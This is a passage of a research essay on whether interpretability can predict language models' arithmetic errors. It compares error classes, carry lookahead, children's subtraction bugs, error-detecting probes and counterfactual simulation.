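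Forecast A's distance of 0.10 is twice the average for a correct forecast, but that isn't enough to reject it. If forecast A were exactly right, about 10% of samples of 100 errors would still produce a log-likelihood gap at least as large as the one observed. Finer categories make the problem worse, because when 100 errors are spread over hundreds of possible answers, most categories will contain one error or none.

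Randomness in the model's output also limits the score. Suppose a model that fails on 147 + 255 writes 392 in 70% of its wrong answers and 302 in the rest. A forecast that names one wrong answer can be right at most 70% of the time. Rerunning the model and counting how often two wrong answers agree gives a rough estimate of this limit, but the estimate is too low, at 58% in this example (0.7² + 0.3²). If the model always chooses its highest-scoring token, it should give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, and this limit disappears.

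### Wrong answers to sums of up to 100 digits

In February 2026, researchers at Google published *AI-rithmetic*, which classifies the wrong answers of models from 2025 and earlier. They generated 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 in all, and asked the models for just the answer. They accepted a reply with several numbers if any of them was right.

Accuracy fell well below 100% for all six models as the numbers grew longer, though not steadily. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed most of its errors, but it still failed when it didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

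Two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model seems to add the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. *AI-rithmetic* counts an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits match the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers up to ten places.

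In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is either 1 too high, when the column to its right totals 9, or 1 too low, when that column totals 10. The total includes any incoming carry, so a column totalling 9 only just fails to produce a carry and one totalling 10 only just produces one. For example, any answer in the thirties to 10 + 19 (correct answer 29) is a close carry error, as is any answer in the twenties to 11 + 19 (correct answer 30).

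| Model | Errors that fit either class |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

The two highest totals are similar, but the mix of errors in each is very different. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments, as were most of GPT-5's. A forecast based on the error distribution of either Claude or Gemini would have done badly on the other. The remaining errors included runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long.

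Misalignment errors were related to how the models split numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use one token per digit, usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits. But the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help if they are all the same length.

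### What the coin-toss rule fits and what it tests

Under the coin-toss rule in *AI-rithmetic*, a model has the same chance *p* of making an error at every close carry. The rule implies that the model gets exactly *i* close carries right before its first error with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. *AI-rithmetic* fits *p* to the error rate on sums with 15 close carries, leaving out sums with other kinds of error, and tests the rule only on where the first error falls.

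When *p* is about 4.5%, half the sums fail, and the first error should occur at the first close carry in 4.5% of sums and at the fifteenth in 2.4%. Several models made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry, which fits a general rise in accuracy near the end of the number.

The noise ceiling limits what this test can detect. If the sums came from the main set of 10,000, only about 440 of them had 15 close carries. At a 50% failure rate, about 20 of those would have their first error at the first close carry and about 10 at the last, so a moderate departure from the rule could easily go unnoticed.

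A harder test would keep the *p* fitted to sums with 15 close carries and use it to forecast the error rate on sums with more or fewer. With *p* at 4.5%, a model should fail on 21% of sums with 5 close carries and 60% of those with 20. Either forecast could be wrong even if *p* fits the sums with 15.

### How many errors would fit by chance

The share of errors that fit a class means little without the share that would fit by chance. A wide enough class would include nearly everything. In long random sums, about half of all columns receive a carry, which gives these probabilities for the two borderline totals:

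P(total = 9) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.095

P(total = 10) = 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.095

In the first line, the digits sum to 9 without an incoming carry or to 8 with one. In the second, they sum to 10 without a carry or to 9 with one. Together these cases make up 19% of columns, which agrees with the paper's estimate of about 20%.

A digit that is 1 too high for reasons unrelated to carrying therefore has a 9.5% chance of standing next to a total of 9 and counting as a close carry error. The chance is the same for a digit that is 1 too low. If the wrong digit is completely random, it is off by 1 only about 20% of the time, so the chance falls to about 2%:

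| Definition of a carry error | Random digit off by 1 | Random wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| Any first wrong digit that is off by 1 | 100% | 20% |
| Close carry error | 9.5% | 2% |

A random answer is even less likely to count as a misalignment, with a probability of about 0.002% by the paper's estimate, so chance can't explain shares of 56% to 92%. A chart of first wrong digits in *AI-rithmetic* gives further support, because digits off by 1 in the right direction next to a total of 9 or 10 were far more common than any other combination.

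The looser definition in the table is close to that of Wen and colleagues, who treat a digit that is 1 too low as a carry that was too small, and a digit 1 too high as a carry that was too large. This assumes that the model added the column's own digits correctly. They found some support for the assumption in the activations, where carry errors stayed near the boundary between neighbouring digits and other errors scattered more widely. But one can't distinguish a missed carry from a slip of 1 in adding the column by looking only at the answers.

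A low chance rate doesn't identify the cause of an error either. If a model drops a digit near the end of a long number, the digits before it line up as if the model had shifted the whole number by one place, so the answer begins the same way. The misalignment class would include both mistakes.

Some errors fit neither class. In an example from a conference presentation of *A model of errors in transformers*, a model was given 9627541239 + 2928938366 and answered 12556479065 instead of 12556479605. The first wrong digit is off by 6, so this is not a close carry error. The model seems to have swapped the neighbouring digits 6 and 0.

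### Columns whose digits sum to 9

The close carry class combines cases that the lookahead hypothesis treats differently. Under the one-digit lookahead rule of Baeumel and colleagues, a model adding two numbers has to guess only when the digits in the next column sum to 9. But close carries also occur where they sum to 8 or 10:

| Digits in the next column sum to | Incoming carry | Example | Share of close carries | Lookahead rule |
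|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | 246 + 145 = 391 | 24% | Always right |
| 9 | No | 256 + 142 = 398 | 26% | Guess |
| 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 = 401 | 26% | Guess |
| 10 | No | 252 + 151 = 403 | 24% | Always right |

Columns whose digits sum to 9 make up about 53% (0.10 / 0.19) of close carries. If the lookahead rule is complete, all close carry errors should occur in these columns, apart from a few random slips. Under the coin-toss rule, errors are equally likely at every close carry, so only about 53% of them should occur in these columns.

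Wen and colleagues' noise account gives a figure in between. The carry potential is usually nearer to a whole number at a column whose digits sum to 9 than at the other close carries. With their fitted noise level of 0.05, the formula implies an average error rate of about 28% where the digits sum to 9 and 12% at the other close carries, so about 73% of close carry errors would occur where the digits sum to 9. This figure is only illustrative, because they fitted the noise level to sums of three numbers. It would move towards 100% with less noise and towards 53% with more.

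A sample of 100 close carry errors would estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points, enough to separate the three forecasts. *AI-rithmetic* identified more than 9,000 such errors across its models, but grouped them by column total, which combines the cases. Sorting them by digit sum would require no new runs. If errors were as common where the digits sum to 8 or 10 as where they sum to 9, one-digit lookahead would at best partly explain carry errors in these models.

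The same approach works for longer lookaheads. A model that can look *k* columns ahead should fail only where at least *k* columns in a row sum to 9. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote addition procedures directly into the weights of small Qwen2.5 models. In its reports on all ten versions, the agent said that a run of 5 to 8 such columns can make them fail.

All ten got all 3,000 test sums right, with numbers of up to 30 digits. This isn't evidence against the stated limit, because a random test of that size would contain, on average, only about 0.3 sums with a run of five. The reports do use a mechanism to identify a class of failing inputs, but the agent had built that mechanism rather than discovered it in a trained model.

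The test should use ordinary random sums, because specially constructed ones can be misleading. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compared a model's accuracy on several sets of constructed problems at three stages of training. Accuracy was highest (96.8% to 100%) when a carry passed through every column and lowest (65.6% to 73.8%) when the digits seemed to form a long carry chain but didn't.

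A full chain has a close carry in nearly every column, so the coin-toss rule would have forecast the opposite. For some of the answers in the results, the model could write out its working. The paper also notes that some of the constructed long chains were easier than more varied problems, possibly because a model can recognise their regular pattern.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the *AI-rithmetic* analysis on later models, and its percentages may no longer apply. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 23% and 33% on two tasks, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on both, with 98.5% on multiplication. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on arithmetic and other number tasks, including some with numbers longer than the usual range. Such tests measure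 accuracy, which doesn't show whether the remaining errors have the same distribution.

One result for a newer model concerns the form of its wrong answers, although the task was counting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked seven models to count the items in long lists. Once the lists became too long for Gemini 3.7 Flash to count reliably, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. None of the other six models was off by a round hundred, but they were tested only on lists of up to 300 items.

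The researchers then tested whether the model had the right count but slipped when writing the hundreds digit. If so, the errors should have changed when it wrote the number differently, but they didn't go away. The answer was exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors when the model wrote the number in words, and in 42 of 58 when it put spaces between the digits. The mistake therefore came before the final answer, perhaps in the model's written reasoning.

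### Repair theory and children's subtraction

Psychologists studying children's arithmetic faced the same scoring problem decades earlier. Many children who make subtraction errors consistently follow a faulty procedure, which researchers called a bug. Researchers can use a bug to predict the exact digits of the wrong answers. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) describes a bug that gives 98 instead of 188 for 305 − 117, but gives the correct answer, 198, for 315 − 117.

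Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, tried to derive the bugs from a general mechanism. They deleted steps from the correct procedure, as if a child had forgotten or never learned them. On some problems, the incomplete procedure reaches an impasse, and the child improvises a repair to get past it. The theory also filters out certain repairs, such as one that leaves a blank in the middle of the answer.

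The same gap in knowledge can produce several wrong answers. *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) gives the example of a child who can't borrow from a zero and tries 305 − 109, where the correct answer is 196. If the child skips the step of reducing the zero, the answer is 206. If the child reduces the 3 instead, it is 106.

To count as a success, the theory had to generate the bugs that children have and avoid "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that experts agreed no child would ever follow them. VanLehn later added a theory of how children learn the incomplete procedures from examples. These are the counts for the two versions:

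| | 1980 theory | 1983 theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs observed in children | 89 | 76 |
| Generated and observed | 21 | 25 |
| Observed but not generated | 68 | 51 |
| Generated but never observed | 11 | 24 |
| Star-bugs among those never observed | 1 | 7 |

The 1980 theory also generated one correct procedure. The later theory generated a third of the observed bugs, and about half of the bugs it generated had been observed. VanLehn called such figures "meaningless in isolation" and compared theories on the same data instead. The original repair theory generated 12 of the 76 observed bugs under the 1983 way of counting, and a rival theory by Richard Young and Tim O'Shea generated 10.

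VanLehn also considered how easily a theorist could adjust each theory to fit the data. Young and O'Shea produced some bugs by adding a rule for each one, which VanLehn saw as restating the data. Brown and VanLehn had raised the number of observed bugs their own theory generated to 43 by adding nine conditions that could trigger a repair, but they left these conditions out of the theory because they had chosen them to fit the data.

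The score depended heavily on whether the comparison used individual bugs or combinations of them. Many children have several bugs at once, and the 1983 study found 134 different combinations. The theory generated 119, of which only 11 matched. A theory that generates a third of the individual bugs will get far fewer of the combinations right, just as a model of errors in single digits will match few complete wrong answers.

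Any theory of bugs was also limited in how much it could explain. In the main sample of 1,013 children, a diagnostic program found consistent bugs in 34%. Another 20% made only careless slips, 10% made no errors, and the program could not analyse the rest, mostly because they made too many slips.

Some of the theory's successes were real predictions. When Brown and VanLehn first tested it in September 1979, researchers had observed only 16 of the procedures it generated. By December, they report, six more had turned up, although their totals differ by one. They also published the ten other plausible bugs the theory generated and said they expected to find them. The 17 studies of arithmetic in transformers contain no dated forecast like that list.

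The 1983 theory had a similar success with existing data. VanLehn and two other analysts had searched the children's tests thoroughly for bugs. The computer model then generated procedures they hadn't thought of, and VanLehn added 44 new bugs to the diagnostic program's catalogue. When the program reanalysed the tests, it found six of the new bugs, 20 times in all. Nobody had recognised these patterns in the answers before, so the patterns couldn't have shaped the theory.

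Repair theory also predicted how children's errors would change. If a bug is a repair to an impasse, a child might choose a different repair the next time they reach that impasse, and so switch from one bug to another. Brown and VanLehn had only anecdotal evidence of this in 1980. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that later work found the predicted switches. It also reproduces a test in which one child used three repairs for the same impasse, one of which gave correct answers.

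The evidence was mixed, however. Of 67 children who took two similar tests on consecutive days, 12 kept the same impasses but changed their repairs, as the theory allows. Another 13 had impasses on one test that were missing from the other, a change the theory could not explain.

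## Whether clear right answers make arithmetic too easy a test

Every subtraction has one right answer, which made children's errors easy for psychologists to find. Researchers who study addition in language models have the same advantage. A sceptic could therefore accept every successful prediction of arithmetic errors and still doubt that it tells us much about less tidy tasks. The argument runs as follows:

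1. Arithmetic questions have known right answers, so a computer can find a model's errors automatically.
2. Researchers can generate as many questions as they like and sort them into classes, such as sums with a long carry chain.
3. People already know several ways to add, and these supply hypotheses about what the model does.
4. Many of the tasks we care about lack these advantages.
5. So success in predicting arithmetic errors says little about whether anyone could predict a model's behaviour in those tasks.

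The argument matters because some researchers hope to use interpretability where arithmetic's advantages, such as clear right answers, are missing. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could reveal problems nobody has yet thought to test for. They want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards. For prediction, they rate two families "maybe" and fail the other two.

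### Three kinds of ground truth

The first premise treats ground truth as one thing. A researcher may want to know the right answer, the model's answer, or the mechanism that produces it, and these don't always match. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to give the doctor a grammatical gender, and it writes "El doctor". This is valid, because the English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender. But the model may have chosen the masculine form because it associates doctors with men.

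| | In addition | In the translation example | Needed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Known | Either gender is valid | Forecast errors |
| Model's answer | Visible after a run | Visible after a run | Forecast any behaviour |
| Mechanism | Inferred from experiments | Inferred from experiments | Check the account directly |

Testing a forecast requires a right answer only when the forecast is about errors. Someone could forecast that the model will make doctors masculine and nurses feminine, then run it to check, without deciding which gender is right. The wider claim that knowing a mechanism lets us predict how a model behaves on untested inputs covers all behaviour, not only errors.

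Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made predictions of this kind in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, using only strings that satisfied both of two rules or neither. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to follow its opening partner, as in "(())". The string "())(" satisfies only the counting rule, so the training data did not show whether a model should accept it.

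The researchers looked for attention heads that tracked nesting in ordinary strings. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the ambiguous strings, though about a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head. Still, the result linked what happens inside a model on familiar inputs to its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, without requiring either rule to be the right one.

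Clear right answers can make a mechanism harder to identify, because all correct methods of addition give the same answer. The two bracket rules differ on ambiguous strings, so a model's ordinary output there shows which rule it follows.

We can't see the true mechanism directly in either task, and an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that we have found it. In the bracket models, the most common type of nesting head worked against the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues forced the attention heads to spread their attention evenly, models with this type of head followed the rule more often. The presence of these heads reliably indicated that a model had learned the rule, but the heads did not implement it.

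### Classes that the task doesn't suggest

The second premise is largely true of short sums. Someone could test a small model on every pair of three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000. Ten-digit numbers form about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, far too many to test, but anyone can still sort a sample of them by column sums.

However, these classes come from the structure of addition, and a model's errors may group differently. For example, GPT-J's errors of 10 did not cluster in sums with a carry from the units.

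A better example comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model predicts where to break a line of text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the line contains. The researchers identified the attention heads that matter for counting and examined what else those heads respond to. They then inserted "@@" into a passage to create what they call a visual illusion for the model. As they had predicted, the heads attended to the "@@" as well as to earlier line breaks, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of the next break.

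Someone who knew only the task would have had little reason to treat text containing "@@" as a separate class. The researchers found the class by looking inside the model. This is at best an undated prediction, but it was riskier than predicting that long carries will cause errors.

### Correct algorithms don't predict errors

Known algorithms do supply hypotheses, as the third premise says. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a simple price task. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. The researchers proposed four algorithms, all of which always give the right answer:

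- Check separately whether the price is above the lower limit, then finish the task in one step.
- Check the price against each limit separately, then combine the results.
- Find the midpoint of the range and measure how far the price is from it.
- Treat the range as a single unit and test whether the price falls inside it.

To choose between them, Wu and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from one question into another. They measured how well each algorithm aligns with the network by how often the model's new answer matched what the algorithm would give after the same swap. A randomly chosen part of the internal state scores about 0.5 for the first two algorithms and 0.6 for the others.

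| Algorithm | Questions | Best alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | All | 0.90 |
| Both limits | All | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | All | 0.70 |
| Range as a unit | All | 0.72 |
| Both limits | Answered correctly | 0.88 |
| Both limits | Answered wrongly | 0.71 |

The experiment supported the two algorithms that check limits, which nobody could have singled out from the right answers alone. But Alpaca got about 15% of the questions wrong, and none of the four algorithms can predict any of these errors.

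Wu and colleagues examined 1,000 of the wrong answers. They suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these questions and may only narrowly miss the right answer. Two results support this. The alignment of 0.71 is well above the random level, and the places in the network with high scores were largely the same as before (a correlation of 0.84). However, the two rejected algorithms also scored about 0.71 on all questions. Those algorithms started from a higher random level, so the comparison is rough, but the drop from 0.88 means the model may do something different when it fails.

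Even if the mechanism is the same, this account doesn't identify which prices Alpaca will misjudge. The study also left out ranges narrower than $2.50 or wider than $7.50 because the model made errors on them, but those ranges may have been the most useful for predicting failures. The researchers call for later work to model errors in more detail.

Researchers need a faulty algorithm to predict errors, and knowing the correct one helps them see what could go wrong. One-digit lookahead, for example, is column addition with a shortened carry, and Brown and VanLehn generated children's bugs by deleting steps from the correct procedure. A task without a known procedure gives researchers no steps to alter in this way, so the third premise has more force than the first two.

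### What looking inside adds

Some forecasts based on a mechanism, such as trouble with long carry chains, could also come from the task alone, as the subtasks in Quirke's hackathon report did. To measure what looking inside adds, researchers should compare forecasts made with different amounts of information:

| Information used | Example |
|---|---|
| The task and output format | A list of every sum whose tens digits add up to 9 |
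| The above, plus the model's answers to other questions | The coin-toss rule in *AI-rithmetic* |
| The above, plus the model's internals on other questions | One-digit lookahead |
| The above, plus the model's internals on the same question | A probe that detects errors |

Predictions based on a model's mechanism should be more accurate than the best forecast that uses only the task and the model's past answers, with both tested on the same new questions. Beating a forecast based on the task alone isn't enough, because researchers who study a mechanism have usually seen many of the model's answers too. The comparison is most informative among questions to which the task-only forecast assigns the same risk of error. If it assigns the same risk to every sum whose tens digits add up to 9, a mechanism-based prediction that correctly identifies which of those sums the model will get wrong clearly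 adds information.

No study of arithmetic mechanisms appears to have published this comparison in full. One of the closest is about comparing quantities. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. They measured how close each comparison was with what they call the Quantity Margin:

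Quantity Margin = log₁₀(first quantity / second quantity)

Both quantities must be in the same unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is about −0.04, and the minus sign means the second quantity is larger. Accuracy fell as the margin approached zero, which was easy to predict.

The researchers then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer to the other. They calculated features from the questions, fitted the features' weights to the model's preferences on 20,000 questions, and tested the result on 5,000 more. The table gives the share of the variation in preferences (*R*²) that each set of features explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. The last column covers pairs in which one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

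| Features | All questions | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity Margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All heuristic features | 0.886 | 0.687 |

On close comparisons, the margin explains almost none of the variation, while two crude cues, which length has the larger number and which has the larger unit, explain about three quarters of it. A model that used only these cues would have to get either "110 cm or 1.2 m" or "130 cm or 1.2 m" wrong. In both questions the first length has the larger number and the second has the larger unit, so the model would choose the same side each time.

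Sasaki and colleagues made all of these successful predictions without looking inside the model. They derived the cues from the structure of the task and each cue's weight from the model's preferences. When they looked inside afterwards, they found they could steer the model's answers more reliably through the differences in number and unit than through the rival variables. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that examining the internals would have improved the predictions.

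The results also show that the choice of rival matters a great deal. On close comparisons, the two cues look remarkable next to the Quantity Margin. A researcher who had found the cues inside the model and compared them only with the margin would have credited the internals for something that can be learned from the answers.

Li and colleagues compared how well internal and external information predicted which held-out bracket models would follow the nesting rule. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen model that follows the rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The presence of a nesting head scored 0.85, and a broader set of attention statistics scored 0.88. A forecast from three facts about how the researchers had built and trained each model scored 0.95.

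The internal information did have an advantage on unfamiliar kinds of model. It still predicted the rule when the held-out models had a combination of depth and training settings missing from the fitting data, whereas the external facts no longer did.

### Probes that detect arithmetic errors

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* reports the most accurate predictions for addition itself. Its probes read the activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B at the equals sign and predict whether the first digit of the answer will be right. The researchers used 800 three-digit sums, split about equally between right and wrong answers, and kept 30% of them for testing. Most probes exceeded 90% accuracy, and the best reached about 95%. The only baseline was 50%, the accuracy of always giving the same verdict.

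A rule that looks only at the question might do nearly as well as the probes. For example, it could predict an error whenever the tens digits add up to 9. On a balanced set, this rule would score about 95% if all the model's errors were on such questions, and about 75% if only 60% were. Sorting the model's errors by the sum of the tens digits would show how much of the probes' accuracy this kind of rule could match.

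Some evidence suggests that the error detectors do more than read the digits. At layer 5, other probes could identify each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, yet the error detectors were close to chance in the early layers and became accurate only in later ones. This isn't conclusive, because the column sums may also be easier to read in later layers. A direct test would use only sums whose tens digits add up to 9, half of which the model answered wrongly. The simple rule would score 50% on these, so a detector that scored higher would be using information the rule doesn't use.

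The balanced test also makes the probes look more useful than they would be on ordinary sums. The model gets only 1.04% of ordinary sums wrong, so a detector that was right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers would raise about five false alarms for every error it caught.

The probes transferred to other settings. Trained on bare sums, they were about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems when the model wrote each step as an equation. When the model wrote freely, the best detector reached 72%. In one experiment, a detector correctly flagged 178 wrong steps, and asking the model to redo them fixed up to 21. But the probes only work once the model has been run on a question, so they can't be used to list the failing inputs beforehand.

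Probes trained on other subjects work poorly on mathematics. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model starts answering, whether its answer will be correct. They tested three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, where they beat both black-box methods and the models' own stated confidence, but they did poorly on questions that require mathematical reasoning. The success of the addition probes suggests that mathematical errors also have detectable signs inside the model, though perhaps different ones. So we can't assume that arithmetic differs from other subjects only in being easier.

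### Predicting correctness in other tasks

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, carried out a broader test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose five tasks:

- identifying which of two names in a sentence is not repeated
- the price task from the Alpaca study
- naming the country a city is in
- multiple-choice exam questions
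- obeying an instruction to feign ignorance of the Harry Potter books

For each task, they used ordinary prompts to find where the model represents one or two key steps. They then altered the prompts in two ways that made the model less accurate without changing the task, which gave ten tests in all. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has carried out the key step correctly. In the name task, this step is working out whether the unrepeated name came first or second. Suppose the model answers a new question with the first name. The researchers copy the internal signal for that position into several other questions that the model answered correctly. If the signal is sound, the model should give the first name in those questions too. The more reliably it does so, the more likely the original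 answer is to be right.

Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The confidence column shows the best result from four measures based on the model's output probabilities. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Task accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
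| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Different example cities | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Misleading extra exam option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer Harry Potter passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Reworded Harry Potter prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

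Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. It was also stable across seven versions of the city task, each with example cities from a different country, scoring between 0.92 and 0.95, while one of the confidence scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.90. The method needs no wrong answers for training, which would help with models that rarely make arithmetic errors.

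These results are good evidence that researchers can test predictions from mechanisms outside arithmetic. They also suggest that better accounts of a mechanism tend to make better predictions. The places in the network where swaps changed the model's answer more reliably generally predicted correctness better, although this relationship did not hold among the very best places.

But this is error detection, like the addition probes, because the researchers have to run the model on each question, and then several more times for the swaps. Huang and colleagues also didn't compare their method with a forecast based only on the question's wording. All five tasks have answers that a computer can mark, so the study doesn't cover cases like the translation of "doctor".

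The tasks differ in how much is known about the method for solving them. Picking out a name or checking a price follows a simple procedure. The exam questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism the researchers could use was the one for choosing among lettered options. On the ordinary exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for the model's confidence. On the ordinary name task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.999, compared with 0.935 for confidence.

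Together with the bracket experiment, this suggests that right answers matter less than the sceptic argues. Internals helped to predict behaviour where the training data favoured neither rule, but they helped less in a task that had right answers and no known procedure. The evidence is limited, however, because the bracket models were tiny and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clearly defined rules. Researchers had a short list of candidate rules in those tasks, as they do in addition.

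### What an easy test can show

Arithmetic is still a difficult test in some respects. Strong models make so few errors on short sums that researchers may have nothing to predict. Large models may also combine several mechanisms. Researchers have described GPT-J's arithmetic both as a bag of heuristics and as rotation on a helix, and both accounts could be partly right. To forecast errors, researchers would then have to predict which mechanism will prevail on a given sum.

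Even if arithmetic is the easiest case, it is still a useful test, because failing an easy test is more informative than passing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of the methods that can predict failures in harder domains would pass a test in arithmetic, as would 60% of the methods that can't. Passing would then multiply the odds that a method works in harder domains by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while failing would multiply them by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth.

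The sceptic is therefore right that a successful forecast of arithmetic errors would be modest evidence about other tasks. Weak methods would often correctly predict that long carries cause errors, but they would rarely predict which sums in a group of similar ones would fail. Success at this harder test would therefore be stronger evidence.

The lookahead hypothesis predicted where errors would occur but got their frequency wrong, even though researchers could write out the full rule and check it on thousands of sums. Anyone who expects precise forecasts in a domain without such rules has to explain why forecasting would be easier there.

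None of the 17 accounts of arithmetic mechanisms included a dated forecast of failing inputs. This is weaker evidence against predicting errors from the mechanism than a run of failed forecasts would be, because attempts might have succeeded. Arithmetic questions are easy to produce, answers can be marked automatically, and anyone can download small models to test. If researchers have rarely tried to name failures in advance even under these conditions, nobody can yet cite arithmetic as proof that understanding a mechanism will reveal failures in translation, medical advice or other tasks where mistakes are harder to recognise.
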